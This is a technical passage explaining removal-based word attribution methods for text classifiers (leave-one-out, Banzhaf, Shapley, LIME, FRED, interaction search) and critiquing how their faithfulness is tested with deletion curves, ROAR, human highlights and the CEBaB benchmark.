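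Whether two words interact can depend on whether their effects are measured in log-odds or in probability. If the log-odds are 0 with neither word, 2 with either word alone and 4 with both, there is no interaction in log-odds. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, which gives an interaction of −0.28. The words look redundant in probability only because probabilities can't rise above 1.

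*Exclusion and Inclusion* (Maji, Bali and colleagues, 2020) computes an effect for every phrase of consecutive words by replacing the phrase with zeros. A text of $n$ words has $n(n+1)/2$ such phrases, or 210 for a text of 20 words. Each change in the output is divided by the output for the intact text, so equal changes in opposite directions get unequal scores. A phrase that raises a probability from 0.05 to 0.50 scores 90%, while one that lowers it from 0.50 to 0.05 scores −900%. Using the plain difference, or the difference in log-odds, avoids this. The method also can't isolate the joint effect of words that are far apart. In "not by any means bad", the only phrase that contains both "not" and "bad" is the whole text.

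### Masking words at random

An experimenter can sample many contexts instead of using just one. In random token dropout, the experimenter makes several thousand copies of a review and independently masks each word in each copy with probability one half. For each word, the experimenter then compares the classifier's average output on the copies that kept it with the average on those that lost it. Random masking of hidden units follows the same design.

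The difference between the two averages is an estimate of the word's Banzhaf value,

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \big[u(S\cup\{i\}) - u(S)\big],$$

which gives every subset $S$ of the other words the same weight. The Shapley value averages the same differences with a weight that depends on how many words $S$ contains. According to Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, that weight is

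$$\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

With two words, every subset has a weight of one half under both rules, so random dropout would also give "not" 1.25 and "bad" −0.25. With three words, the two values can differ. Suppose the log-odds are 2 if at least one of "superb", "wonderful" and "moving" is present, and 0 otherwise. Adding a word then changes the log-odds only when the other two are missing. The Shapley rule gives that case a weight of 1/3 and the Banzhaf rule gives it 1/4, so each word has a Shapley value of 0.67 and a Banzhaf value of 0.5. Shapley values always add up to the full effect, which is 2 here, but the Banzhaf values add up to 1.5. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes this difference and says that the two often rank features similarly in practice.

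The weights matter more in longer texts. In a review of 20 words, with a dropout rate of one half, 98% of the copies keep between 5 and 14 of the other 19 words, and only one in 524,288 keeps them all. Random dropout at this rate therefore measures a word's effect in a review missing about half its other words, where the classifier may respond to the damage itself. At a dropout rate of 0.1, about one copy in seven keeps all the other words. But each word is then missing from only a tenth of the copies, so an equally precise estimate usually needs more copies. The result is also no longer a Banzhaf value, because subsets with many words count more.

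*Stochastic Amortization* (2024) describes an unbiased estimator of Banzhaf values that uses every masked copy of the text to estimate the value of every word. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of copies, so halving the error takes four times as many copies.

### LIME and its weights

LIME, which also removes random sets of words and fits a linear formula to the outputs, draws its copies differently. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the steps. For each copy, LIME first picks how many distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely. It then picks that many words at random and deletes every occurrence of each. The default is 5,000 copies. LIME fits the formula so as to match the outputs of lightly edited copies most closely. If a copy has lost a share $t$ of its distinct words,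 its weight is

$$\pi(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

With the default bandwidth $\nu = 0.25$, a copy missing 10% of its words has a weight of 0.98, one missing half has a weight of 0.50, and one missing 90% has a weight of 0.02. Each word's score is its coefficient in the fitted formula.

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth $\nu$, and the choice can reverse the sign of a word's coefficient. In one of their examples, the coefficient of "came" was negative with $\nu$ near 0.1 and positive with $\nu$ above 0.2. Interactions between words can cause such reversals. With a narrow bandwidth, the coefficients depend on nearly intact texts, while a wide one gives more weight to fragments, where a word may have lost the context that changed its effect. For example, "bad" has opposite effects in "not bad" and by itself.

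*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) points out that leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and Banzhaf values are all LIME coefficients under particular weightings. Banzhaf values, for example, weight all subsets of words equally. Choosing among these methods therefore means choosing how much each masked version of the text counts.

It also means choosing how much computation to use. The table gives the number of classifier outputs needed to score every word, phrase or pair exactly.

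| Score | Other words present | Outputs for $n$ words | Outputs for 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | All | $n+1$ | 21 |
| All consecutive phrases | All outside the phrase | $n(n+1)/2+1$ | 211 |
| All pairs, other words in place | All outside the pair | $n(n+1)/2+1$ | 211 |
| Banzhaf value | Every subset, equal weights | $2^n$ | 1,048,576 |
| Shapley value | Every subset, each size with equal total weight | $2^n$ | 1,048,576 |
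| LIME | Every subset, more weight for longer ones | $2^n$ | 1,048,576 |

Nobody runs the last three methods exactly on long texts, but Covert and colleagues describe how sampling makes them practical. For a short review of 20 words, removing each word and then each pair of words is a reasonable start. This takes 211 outputs, including the one for the full text, and would show that the words' effects depend on each other in both "not bad" and "superb, wonderful". It would still miss three interchangeable words, because removing any two of them changes nothing.

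### When single-word scores can't reproduce the outputs

Scores that add up for the full text can be far off once some words are missing. In "not bad", the Shapley values correctly give 1.25 − 0.25 = 1 for both words together. For "not" alone they give 1.25, where the classifier's output is −0.5, and for "bad" alone they give −0.25 instead of −2. A linear formula with equal weights for all four versions spreads the error more evenly. It is

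$$-0.875 + 1.25\cdot[\text{not}] - 0.25\cdot[\text{bad}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise. It misses every version by 0.875, a quarter of the interaction.

*Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem arises more generally. If explanations must come from a class of formulas simpler than the models they explain, then for some models no single formula can match the output on every masked version of the text. Researchers must then accept errors, use different formulas for different masked versions, or allow more complicated formulas.

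Adding terms for pairs or larger groups of words to a formula doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Zhang and colleagues masked whole sentences of IMDB reviews and measured how well several methods recovered the effects of single sentences, pairs and triples, using a sum of squared errors (lower is better). A standard method for Shapley values scored 1.39 and LIME 5.34. Two extensions of Shapley values that include pairs did worse, at 7.01 and 15.53. Zhang and colleagues' own method, with terms for up to three sentences, scored 0.17. The measure favors their method, because the method is fitted to the same effects that are used to score it.

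Qin and colleagues describe the terms for groups as AND interactions. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, and their joint term counts only if neither is masked. For a group $S$, the term is

$$I(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, u(L).$$

"Not bad" has terms of −0.5, −2 and 3.5, which add up to the output of 1. A text of 20 words has over a million possible terms, but *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that a small set of strong interactions dominates the predictions of large language models. It also gives theoretical conditions under which most interactions are negligible. One condition is that the network does not rely on very large groups of words.

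If few interactions matter, a search doesn't need to test them all. Kang and colleagues use an error-correcting code to choose which sets of words to mask, so that they can identify the groups with large effects from the outputs. Their method handles texts of about 1,000 words or sentences, but at that length it needs tens of thousands of outputs per text. On long inputs, its formula reproduced the outputs for randomly masked texts up to 20% better than single-word methods did, though it can fail if many interactions matter. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) found that large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same words, and used this to cut the number of outputs needed about tenfold. It fits decision trees to the outputs and reads the interactions from the trees. Across 54 datasets, a newer tree-based method by Thies and colleagues had lower errors than both *ProxySPEX* and a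 leading regression method. The newer method can also correct the trees' remaining errors, but this correction often makes the estimates worse for groups of more than two words.

In one example from Kang and colleagues, the trolley problem is changed so that the runaway trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered a true-or-false question about this version wrongly 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". The interaction search found that both occurrences, together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model toward the wrong answer as a group. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. The group fits that explanation better than "trolley" alone, though one example can't establish that overfitting was the cause.

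Estimates of interactions among many words are also more sensitive to the classifier's odd responses to masked text. The interaction term for five words combines 32 outputs, so if each has an independent error of about 0.1, the term will be off by about 0.57. A strong interaction in a large group may therefore reflect how the classifier handles fragments, and is worth checking with another removal operator.

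### Averaging over the surrounding words

Jin and colleagues wanted a phrase's score to be independent of the sentence it happens to be in. Their method, Sampling and Occlusion, has a language model propose new words for the positions around the phrase. For each proposal, it compares the classifier's output with the phrase and with padding tokens in its place, and then averages the differences:

$$\phi(P) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s(P, c_k) - s(\text{padding}, c_k)\big].$$

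Here $s$ is the classifier's score and $c_k$ is the $k$-th version of the context. For example, to score "very" in "The film is very interesting", the method may replace "is" and "interesting" but keeps "very" until the padding step. Input marginalization instead replaces the word under study and keeps the context.

Most contexts sampled to score "bad" in "not bad" would not contain "not". If "not" appeared in one of ten samples, and "bad" had an effect of 1.5 there and −2 in the other nine, its average effect would be −1.65. This makes the interaction easier to see, because the score of "not bad" then differs sharply from the sum of the scores of "not" and "bad".

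Jin and colleagues tested the method on BERT with film reviews, using 20 samples of 10 neighboring words. They compared word scores with the coefficients of a simple linear classifier, and phrase scores with sentiment ratings from human annotators.

| Method | Correlation for words | Correlation for phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Padding out the phrase in its own sentence | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Giving BERT the phrase alone | 0.20 | 0.49 |
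| Sampling and Occlusion | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The improvement is large, but the comparison favors a method that averages over contexts. A linear classifier gives each word one coefficient for all texts, and the annotators rated phrases for their general sentiment. Neither the coefficients nor the ratings show what BERT did with "bad" in a particular review, where the positive score of 1.5 may be correct. The method is best for learning how a classifier usually treats a phrase. With 20 samples, scoring each phrase requires 40 classifier outputs.

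### The smallest set of words that flips the label

Another way to handle interactions is to search for a set of words instead of scoring each one. Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set $R$ whose removal changes the predicted label. Suppose a review's log-odds are 1.2 with both "superb" and "wonderful" present, 1 with either word removed, and −1 with both removed. The smallest set that flips the label contains both words, even though each has a leave-one-out score of only 0.2.

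Trying every set is impossible for a review of 120 words, which has more than $10^{36}$ of them. Li and colleagues trained a second network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from rewards. It goes through the review and decides whether to keep or erase each word. Its reward is

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{label changes}] \;-\; \gamma \sum_{\text{sentences}}\ \sum_{t} |z_t - z_{t-1}|,$$

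where $z_t$ is 1 if it erases word $t$ and 0 otherwise. Flipping the label with one word earns 1, with two words 0.5 and with ten words 0.1. The second part charges $\gamma$ for every switch between keeping and erasing within a sentence, so the network prefers to erase whole phrases. The sentiment classifier itself stays fixed.

They used about 870,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews in which guests rated aspects such as service, location, rooms and value from 1 to 5. Ratings of different aspects tend to agree, so for each aspect they selected the 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from the others. They compared a recurrent network with a memory network, which uses attention to pick out relevant words and sentences. In the examples they show, the erased phrases mostly concern the right aspect. The recurrent network needed more erasures, and the search sometimes deleted passages about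 other aspects.

Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the memory network was the better model. They may be right, but the search relies on each classifier's own hidden vectors, so it may have worked less well with the recurrent network and found larger sets than necessary. The recurrent network was also a weak classifier, with an accuracy of 30% for rooms and 31% for value. With five possible ratings, a change from 4 to 5 also counts as much as a change from 1 to 5.

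Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, look for small sets with random dropout. Their method, FRED, perturbs each word with probability one half. For any set $c$ of words, it computes the drop

$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}[f] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{all of } c \text{ missing}],$$

and returns the smallest set with a drop of at least 15% of the average output. For a single masked word, the drop is half the Banzhaf value, because the overall average lies midway between the averages with and without the word.

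On the probability scale, the four versions of "superb, wonderful" average 0.79. Without "superb" the average is 0.69, a drop of 13%, and without both words it is 0.50, a drop of 37%. FRED would therefore return both words. For "not bad" it would return only "not". A small set like this is enough to undo a decision, but it can leave out words that helped produce it. Lopardo and colleagues prove that when a classifier predicts yes only if several particular words are all present, FRED returns just one of them, the word with the fewest occurrences.

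FRED uses about 3,000 copies, so that for any given set of up to ten words, at least one copy probably lacks them all. But on average only about three copies lack a given set of ten, too few to give a reliable mean output. A search through thousands of such sets will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. Rerunning the classifier with exactly the chosen words removed would check the estimate and takes little compute.

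In tests on restaurant reviews with RoBERTa, removing FRED's words lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.55 on average, compared with 0.53 for LIME's. With DistilBERT on IMDB reviews, FRED's sets of words covered 39% of the text, yet removing them lowered confidence by only 0.02. Those reviews may contain many words that can stand in for each other, or the classifier may keep its prediction when it sees many unknown tokens, which Lopardo and colleagues substituted for the removed words.

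FRED can also replace words with others of the same part of speech and the opposite sentiment, such as "bad" for "great". This makes important words stand out, but it measures the effect of reversing the review's opinion, which can be much larger than the effect of removing it.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A word is necessary for a label if removing it would change the label, and sufficient if adding it to a text with a different label would produce that label. In the hotel-style example where the rest of the text contributes −1 to the log-odds, neither "superb" nor "wonderful" is necessary, because either one alone keeps the label positive. Each is sufficient when the other is absent, since adding it raises the log-odds from −1 to 1. "Not" and "bad" are both necessary for the positive label of "not bad", but adding either one to an empty text lowers the score.

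Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, use probabilities of necessity and sufficiency to find words that truly affect sentiment. Let $T$ be 1 if a text contains the word, and let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be the text's label with and without it. For a positive word, the probabilities for texts with the same other words $X$ are

$$PN = P\big(Y(0)=0 \mid T=1, Y=1, X\big), \qquad PS = P\big(Y(1)=1 \mid T=0, Y=0, X\big).$$

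They turned to these measures because average effects shrink when a sentence contains several words with the same sentiment. In reviews of Kindle books, they grouped texts by the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, leaving out the word under study. The average effect of a positive word was 0.547 when the numbers were equal, 0.459 with one extra positive word, 0.289 with two and 0.239 with three. The effect of negative words shrank similarly, from −0.493 to −0.207. "Excellent" could therefore fall below a fixed threshold and be treated as irrelevant because it often appears beside words such as "marvelous".

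These effects concern the sentiment label of a text and not the output of a fixed classifier. Each review has only one observed label, so Cheng and colleagues need an assumption called monotonicity: a word may never raise the sentiment of some texts and lower that of others. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of a positive label with and without the word, their formulas for a positive word simplify to

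$$PN = \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}, \qquad PS = \frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

Suppose "excellent" raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.80 in a neutral sentence, and from 0.85 to 0.95 in one that also contains "marvelous". The effect falls from 0.50 to 0.10 and necessity falls from 0.63 to 0.11, but sufficiency hardly changes, from 0.71 to 0.67. Like average effects, necessity can therefore make "excellent" look irrelevant when a similar word is present, while sufficiency still shows its influence.

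Monotonicity seems plausible for "excellent" but not for "not", which makes "bad" more positive and "good" more negative. The assumption rules out this kind of interaction. Cheng and colleagues use the measures to choose words for training new classifiers, which were 0.1 to 4.9 percentage points more accurate on reviews from a different source than classifiers trained the ordinary way. This supports using the measures in training, but it doesn't show which words an existing classifier relies on.

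Answering the same questions about a fixed classifier requires no monotonicity assumption, because an experimenter can run the classifier on a text both with and without the word. The necessity of "excellent" for that classifier is the share of positively labelled reviews containing the word that change label when it is removed. Its sufficiency is the share of negatively labelled reviews that become positive when it is added. The measured sufficiency again depends on where the experimenter inserts the word.

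## How estimated effects are tested

A score that is only the change in output when a mask token replaces a word needs no testing, because running the classifier with and without the mask gives the exact value. But LIME's coefficients and sampled Shapley values are estimates, and most people read even an exact score as a measure of how much the classifier relied on the word. Explanations have no ground truth to check this against, as Pham and colleagues note. The training labels show whether a review is positive, not which words a particular classifier uses or how much weight it gives them. Researchers therefore use indirect tests of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction.

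### Removing the top-ranked words

The most common tests check what happens when the words with the highest scores disappear together. For a deletion curve, the experimenter ranks a review's words by score, removes the top one, then the top two and so on, and records the output each time. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly. Let $u(S)$ again be the output when only the words in $S$ are available, $D$ the whole text and $R_k$ its $k$ top-ranked words. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, describe a common summary called the area over the perturbation curve:

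$$A = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big[u(D)-u(D\setminus R_k)\big].$$

Here $L$ is the number of words to remove. The final score is the average of $A$ over all texts, and higher is better. Pham and colleagues instead measure the area under the curve of outputs until 20% of the tokens are removed, so lower is better.

Scores that are correct for each individual word can do badly on this test. Suppose a review contains the interchangeable words "superb" and "wonderful", which together add 2.2 to the log-odds, and "pleasant", which always adds 0.5. The exact leave-one-out scores are 0.5 for "pleasant" and 0.2 for each of the others. Removing "pleasant" and then "superb" lowers the probability only from 0.94 to 0.88, whereas removing "superb" and "wonderful" lowers it to 0.62. With $L = 2$, ranking "superb" and "wonderful" first gets 0.11, while the leave-one-out ranking gets 0.03. A deletion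 curve measures the effects of groups of words, so it favors methods that account for interactions.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are two related scores. If $K$ is the set of top-ranked words and $u$ is the probability of the label that the classifier gave to the full text, Hase and colleagues define them as

$$\text{Comp} = u(D) - u(D\setminus K), \qquad \text{Suff} = u(D) - u(K).$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should make the classifier less confident. Sufficiency should be low, because the important words alone should keep the classifier confident. Hase and colleagues average each score over four values of $K$, from 5% to 50% of the tokens.

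Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree about the same word. In the short text "superb, wonderful", keeping only "superb" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88, which is almost perfect sufficiency. Removing only "superb" also lowers it to 0.88, which is very poor comprehensiveness. Sufficiency also depends heavily on how the classifier handles fragments. Keeping 5% of a 20-word review leaves one word, and the score is negative whenever that word alone makes the classifier more confident than the full review does.

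Comprehensiveness is the phrase effect of the top-ranked words. When $K$ contains one word, comprehensiveness is that word's leave-one-out score. Using it to check leave-one-out scores is therefore close to comparing a measurement with itself.

### When a method and its test share an operator

Input marginalization averages the classifier's output over BERT's proposals for a missing word. Kim and colleagues tested it with a deletion curve that also relied on BERT, replacing each top-ranked word with BERT's first choice instead of deleting it. Input marginalization beat scores based on padding tokens and unknown tokens. Pham and colleagues reproduced this result on SST-2, the film-review dataset, and then added scores based on plain deletion, which Kim and colleagues had left out. They also ran the ordinary deletion test, which deletes the top-ranked words. The table gives the area under the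 curve, where lower is better. The e-SNLI dataset adds human explanations to the SNLI sentence pairs.

| Dataset and test | Input marginalization | Padding token | Unknown token | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT replaces words | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| SST-2, words disappear | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
| e-SNLI, BERT replaces words | 0.2816 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |
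| e-SNLI, words disappear | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.2506 |

Input marginalization ranks first in every test that uses BERT to replace words. In both tests that delete words, plain deletion ranks first and input marginalization ranks last. The same reversal occurred on SST-2 when Pham and colleagues took the replacement words from RoBERTa instead of BERT.

Both tests are sound as measurements, but neither shows which method better reflects what the classifier relied on. A method that estimates the effect of changing one word, whether by BERT replacement or deletion, should be good at predicting the effect of changing several words the same way. Pham and colleagues point out that sufficiency and comprehensiveness have the same bias in principle, since they too require a choice of what replaces the missing words.

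### Retraining, human highlights and random weights

To avoid this problem, Pham and colleagues compared the two methods on tests that do not track one classifier's output as words are removed. One was ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which Hooker and colleagues had proposed. The experimenter removes the top-ranked words from every training and test example, trains new classifiers on the remaining text and measures their accuracy. If the explanation found the informative words, accuracy should be low. The original accuracy on SST-2 was 92.6%, and the table shows the average accuracy of five new classifiers.

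| Share of words removed | Deletion scores | Input marginalization | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.59% | 76.22% | 89.22% |
| 20% | 68.94% | 70.07% | 87.75% |
| 30% | 67.89% | 66.54% | 85.62% |

Deletion and input marginalization both find far more informative words than random selection. Deletion did significantly better than input marginalization at 10% (p = 0.037), but this was the only significant difference in six comparisons, three of which used BERT to fill the gaps. If the two methods were equally good, six independent tests would produce at least one significant difference about a quarter of the time. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that deletion is better, and it gives no reason to prefer input marginalization.

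ROAR reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the new classifiers train on texts with the same kind of gaps. But they may rely on different words than the original classifier does. If the original uses only "loved", a new one can use "soundtrack" instead when the two words always occur together, and a faithful explanation then fails the test. ROAR measures how much information about the label was removed from the data rather than which words the original classifier used.

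The pattern of removed words may reveal the label. When Pham and colleagues applied ROAR to LIME, accuracy was 75.5% after removing 10% of the words and 77.5% after removing 30%, although removing more words should not raise accuracy. One possible reason is that removing the words that support a positive label takes the praise out of positive reviews and leaves the complaints. A new classifier could then learn to treat leftover complaints as a sign of a positive review.

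When LIME filled gaps with BERT's suggestions, accuracy in the ROAR test was 74.0% after deleting 10% of words and 70.8% after deleting 30%. Both figures were lower, and therefore better, than with ordinary LIME. A shared way of altering text can't explain this result, because this form of ROAR deletes words, as ordinary LIME does, and should therefore favor ordinary LIME. However, the BERT version agreed slightly less well with the words people had highlighted (F1 of 0.557 against 0.568).

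Estimated effects can also be tested against human highlights. Pham and colleagues marked every word whose score exceeded a threshold, chose the best threshold for each method, and compared the marked words with those that annotators considered important. One measure was intersection over union, the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Deletion scored higher than input marginalization on film reviews (0.276 against 0.238), on the e-SNLI words that three annotators had all highlighted (0.341 against 0.281), and on long reading-comprehension passages (0.089 against 0.044).

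Deletion's lead on film reviews comes mostly from recall. It found 61% of the highlighted words and input marginalization found 52%, but input marginalization's choices were more often correct (51% against 48%). On the long passages, the annotators highlighted entire sentences, which benefits a method that marks many words. Deletion marked 27% of the tokens there and input marginalization marked 6%.

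A more basic objection is that the annotators marked evidence for the correct label, not the evidence the classifier used. If a classifier relies on "soundtrack", a faithful explanation will highlight that word and lose points for it. High agreement with the annotators shows that an explanation is plausible to people, but it is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the classifier relies on the same evidence people do, which is often what the researcher wants to find out.

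The last test randomizes the classifier's final layer. Since this changes how the classifier uses every word, the scores should change too. Across three film-review classifiers, an average of 71% of deletion scores changed sign, compared with 62% of input marginalization scores. The average change in size was 0.46 for deletion and 0.31 for input marginalization. Some of that gap arises because input marginalization produces smaller scores on film reviews. But on e-SNLI, where the two methods' scores have the same average size, the change was still larger for deletion, at 0.26 compared with 0.16.

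This fits with the near-zero scores that input marginalization gives to predictable words regardless of how the classifier behaves. The test can detect a method that ignores the classifier, but it can't show that a sensitive method is correct, because a program that assigned new random scores on every run would also show large changes.

### Searching for a high score

If explanations are judged by their sufficiency, one can search directly for words that score well instead of using an explanation method. Hase and colleagues tried this on six datasets, each with ordinary BERT classifiers and with classifiers trained on texts with missing words. Every method could make about 1,000 passes through the network per text. The simplest method, random search, scored random sets of words and kept the best set.

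In the main results, on five of the datasets, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. The largest gap was on SNLI with ordinary classifiers, where the words LIME chose lowered the classifier's confidence by 20.0 points and those from random search raised it by 1.5. On comprehensiveness, LIME did better in 7 of 10 comparisons. Only a more elaborate search beat random search consistently. It started from ten random sets of words and repeatedly swapped words whenever that improved the score.

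The comparison is limited evidence against LIME because random search computes the test score of every candidate before choosing, while LIME fits a formula to the outputs and takes its top words without checking their score. But the result also weakens the case for using sufficiency as a test. A procedure that uses no information about how the classifier works can get an excellent score just by trying many sets, so an excellent score is poor evidence that a method has found the words the classifier relied on in the full text.

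Unfamiliar inputs make the search easier because, among hundreds of odd fragments, some will happen to push the classifier's confidence close to 0 or 1. When Hase and colleagues used classifiers trained on texts with missing words, random search's sufficiency on SNLI worsened from −1.5 to 15.4. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, its comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Part of this change is expected, since a classifier that has learned how little three words reveal will be less confident about them. But the scores alone would make the ordinary classifiers seem easier to explain.

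Hase and colleagues accept optimizing both scores if the classifier has been trained on inputs with missing words. This is reasonable if the user wants to know which tenth of a review is enough to keep the classifier confident, since a search can find exactly that. But the optimized score can't also be independent evidence that the selected words are a good explanation.

### Comparing one classifier with another

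Researchers have also used masking tests to decide which of two classifiers is easier to interpret. They apply the same explanation method to both and judge the classifier with the higher score to be more interpretable. Crothers and colleagues show why this comparison is unfair, using a score called fidelity. The experimenter masks a text's words in order of importance until the predicted label changes. Fidelity is 1 minus the share of words masked at that point, averaged over texts, and a text whose label never changes counts as zero.

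They computed this for BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets, ranking words with Integrated Gradients and replacing masked words with the unknown token. In each cell, BERT comes first and RoBERTa second.

| Dataset | F1 score | Fidelity | Texts whose label never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35% / 36% |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9% / 86% |
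| Toxic comments on news sites | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88% / 94% |
| Tweets about climate change | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 6% / 14% |

On the Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa are almost equally good classifiers, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. About 91% of these comments are not toxic, and removing words from a non-toxic comment rarely makes it toxic. It is therefore reasonable for a classifier to keep predicting "non-toxic" after words are removed, but doing so lowers its fidelity score. For this reason, Crothers and colleagues reject an earlier suggestion that RoBERTa's lower scores show it is less interpretable than BERT.

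One film review shows how a text can get a fidelity of zero even though the ranking looks right. The classifier gives the excerpt "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Masking the three top-ranked words, "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", lowers this to 71.7%. Masking more words raises it again, to 94.8% when only "words" is left. The label never changes, because this classifier tends to label a row of unknown tokens positive. The same ranking might get a high score with a classifier that labels such a row negative.

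Training can also change fidelity greatly. After BERT was trained on comments altered to fool it, its fidelity on unaltered news-site comments rose from 10 to between 32 and 81, depending on how the training comments had been altered. The same kind of training left its fidelity on film reviews almost unchanged. Crothers and colleagues propose calling the property "sensitivity to iterative masking", an accurate name that doesn't imply interpretability. They still consider such tests meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model. Given Pham and colleagues' result, that holds only if the test doesn't share an operator with one of the explanations being compared.

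Tests of this kind are still used for large language models. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) scores each token of a prompt by combining three quantities: how much attention flows from it to the next word, how sharply the output curves when its vector changes, and how much the output distribution changes when the token is masked. The paper evaluates these scores with two measures that disturb the input according to the scores and record how much the output changes. On one of these measures, in a test of long-range word associations with GPT-J, an open model from 2021, HETA got 10.3 and the best alternative got 2.05.

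Part of HETA's score is thus a masking effect, and the test also measures an effect of disturbing the input. This overlap probably doesn't explain all of HETA's lead, since a competitor that also removes parts of the text scored only 1.42. But even a large lead on such a test can't establish that a method is faithful.

Pramanik and colleagues added a more independent test. They built 2,000 paragraphs by joining part of a story to a science passage that answers a question, so the relevant half is known in advance. The language models GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the relevant tokens in the science passage, and only tokens that both had marked counted. The score is the share of importance on those tokens minus the share on the story. HETA again did best, with 5.10 for Llama-3.1 against 3.78 for the runner-up. These numbers must be on a different scale from the one the definition implies, because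 shares that add up to one can't differ by more than one. The design is useful because few models would need the story to answer the question, but the labels again show what a competent reader would use.

Shilpika and colleagues, by contrast, write that their attribution score has correctness built in because they derive it from the laws of probability. The derivation does guarantee that the score equals the logarithm of the probability ratio they define, but no derivation can settle whether the score measures what a user means by importance.

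### Reviews that people rewrote

A better basis for comparison would be a real text that differs from the original in only one respect. *CEBaB* comes close to providing this. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable, changing the opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unmentioned while keeping everything else the same. For instance, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The collection has 15,089 texts in all. Five people labelled each aspect of each text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

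Running a classifier on both versions of a review gives the actual effect of the change on its output. An explanation method has to predict this effect without seeing the rewritten version. If $f(x)$ is the list of probabilities for the five ratings, $x'$ the rewritten review and $E(x)$ the predicted change, the error over a set $P$ of pairs is

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,x')\in P}\text{dist}\big(f(x')-f(x),\;E(x)\big).$$

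The distance can be the ordinary distance between the two lists, or the difference in their directions or lengths as vectors. If a change lowers one probability by 0.4 and raises another by 0.4, and a method predicts a fall of 0.1 and a rise of 0.1, the error in direction is zero but the ordinary distance is 0.42.

Six explanation methods were compared with a simple baseline, which takes another review with the desired combination of opinions and uses the classifier's output for that review. To estimate how better service would change the output for the lobster review, the baseline might use another customer's review that praises the food, decor and service. With BERT, the baseline matched or beat every method on ordinary distance and direction. It beat CausaLM, which trains a model to forget a concept, and tied on direction with INLP, which erases a concept from the hidden vectors.

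The comparison slightly favored the baseline. CausaLM and INLP can only estimate the effect of removing an opinion, so they can't distinguish a change to positive from a change to negative, whereas the baseline uses that information. Still, the result shows that a sophisticated intervention inside a network can predict the effect of a real edit less accurately than simply using another review in place of the edited one.

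The benchmark covers only one task and one kind of text, and it tests concepts instead of words. Many of the edits were substantial, so a rewritten review may differ from the original in length and style as well as in its opinion of the service. Each pair also reflects one person's wording. Another writer would have described the terrible lobster differently, and the classifier might have responded differently to that wording, so even an ideal method would have some error.

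### Learning to predict the effect of an edit

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, used pairs of original and rewritten reviews to train the explanation method. Their causal proxy model starts as a copy of the classifier. It learns to reproduce the classifier's output for an ordinary review and, when the review is given with a special token that stands for "service becomes positive", to produce the classifier's output for the rewritten version. After training, it can predict the effect of an edit without needing a rewritten review.

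A second version reserves a block of hidden units for each aspect (192 units in BERT) instead of using a special token. It replaces the block's values with those from any other review that has the desired opinion. Because the network gets no other information about the change, training forces it to store information about that aspect in the block. This meets the requirement that a latent feature sit in a known place (premise 4), but in a new network, not in the original classifier.

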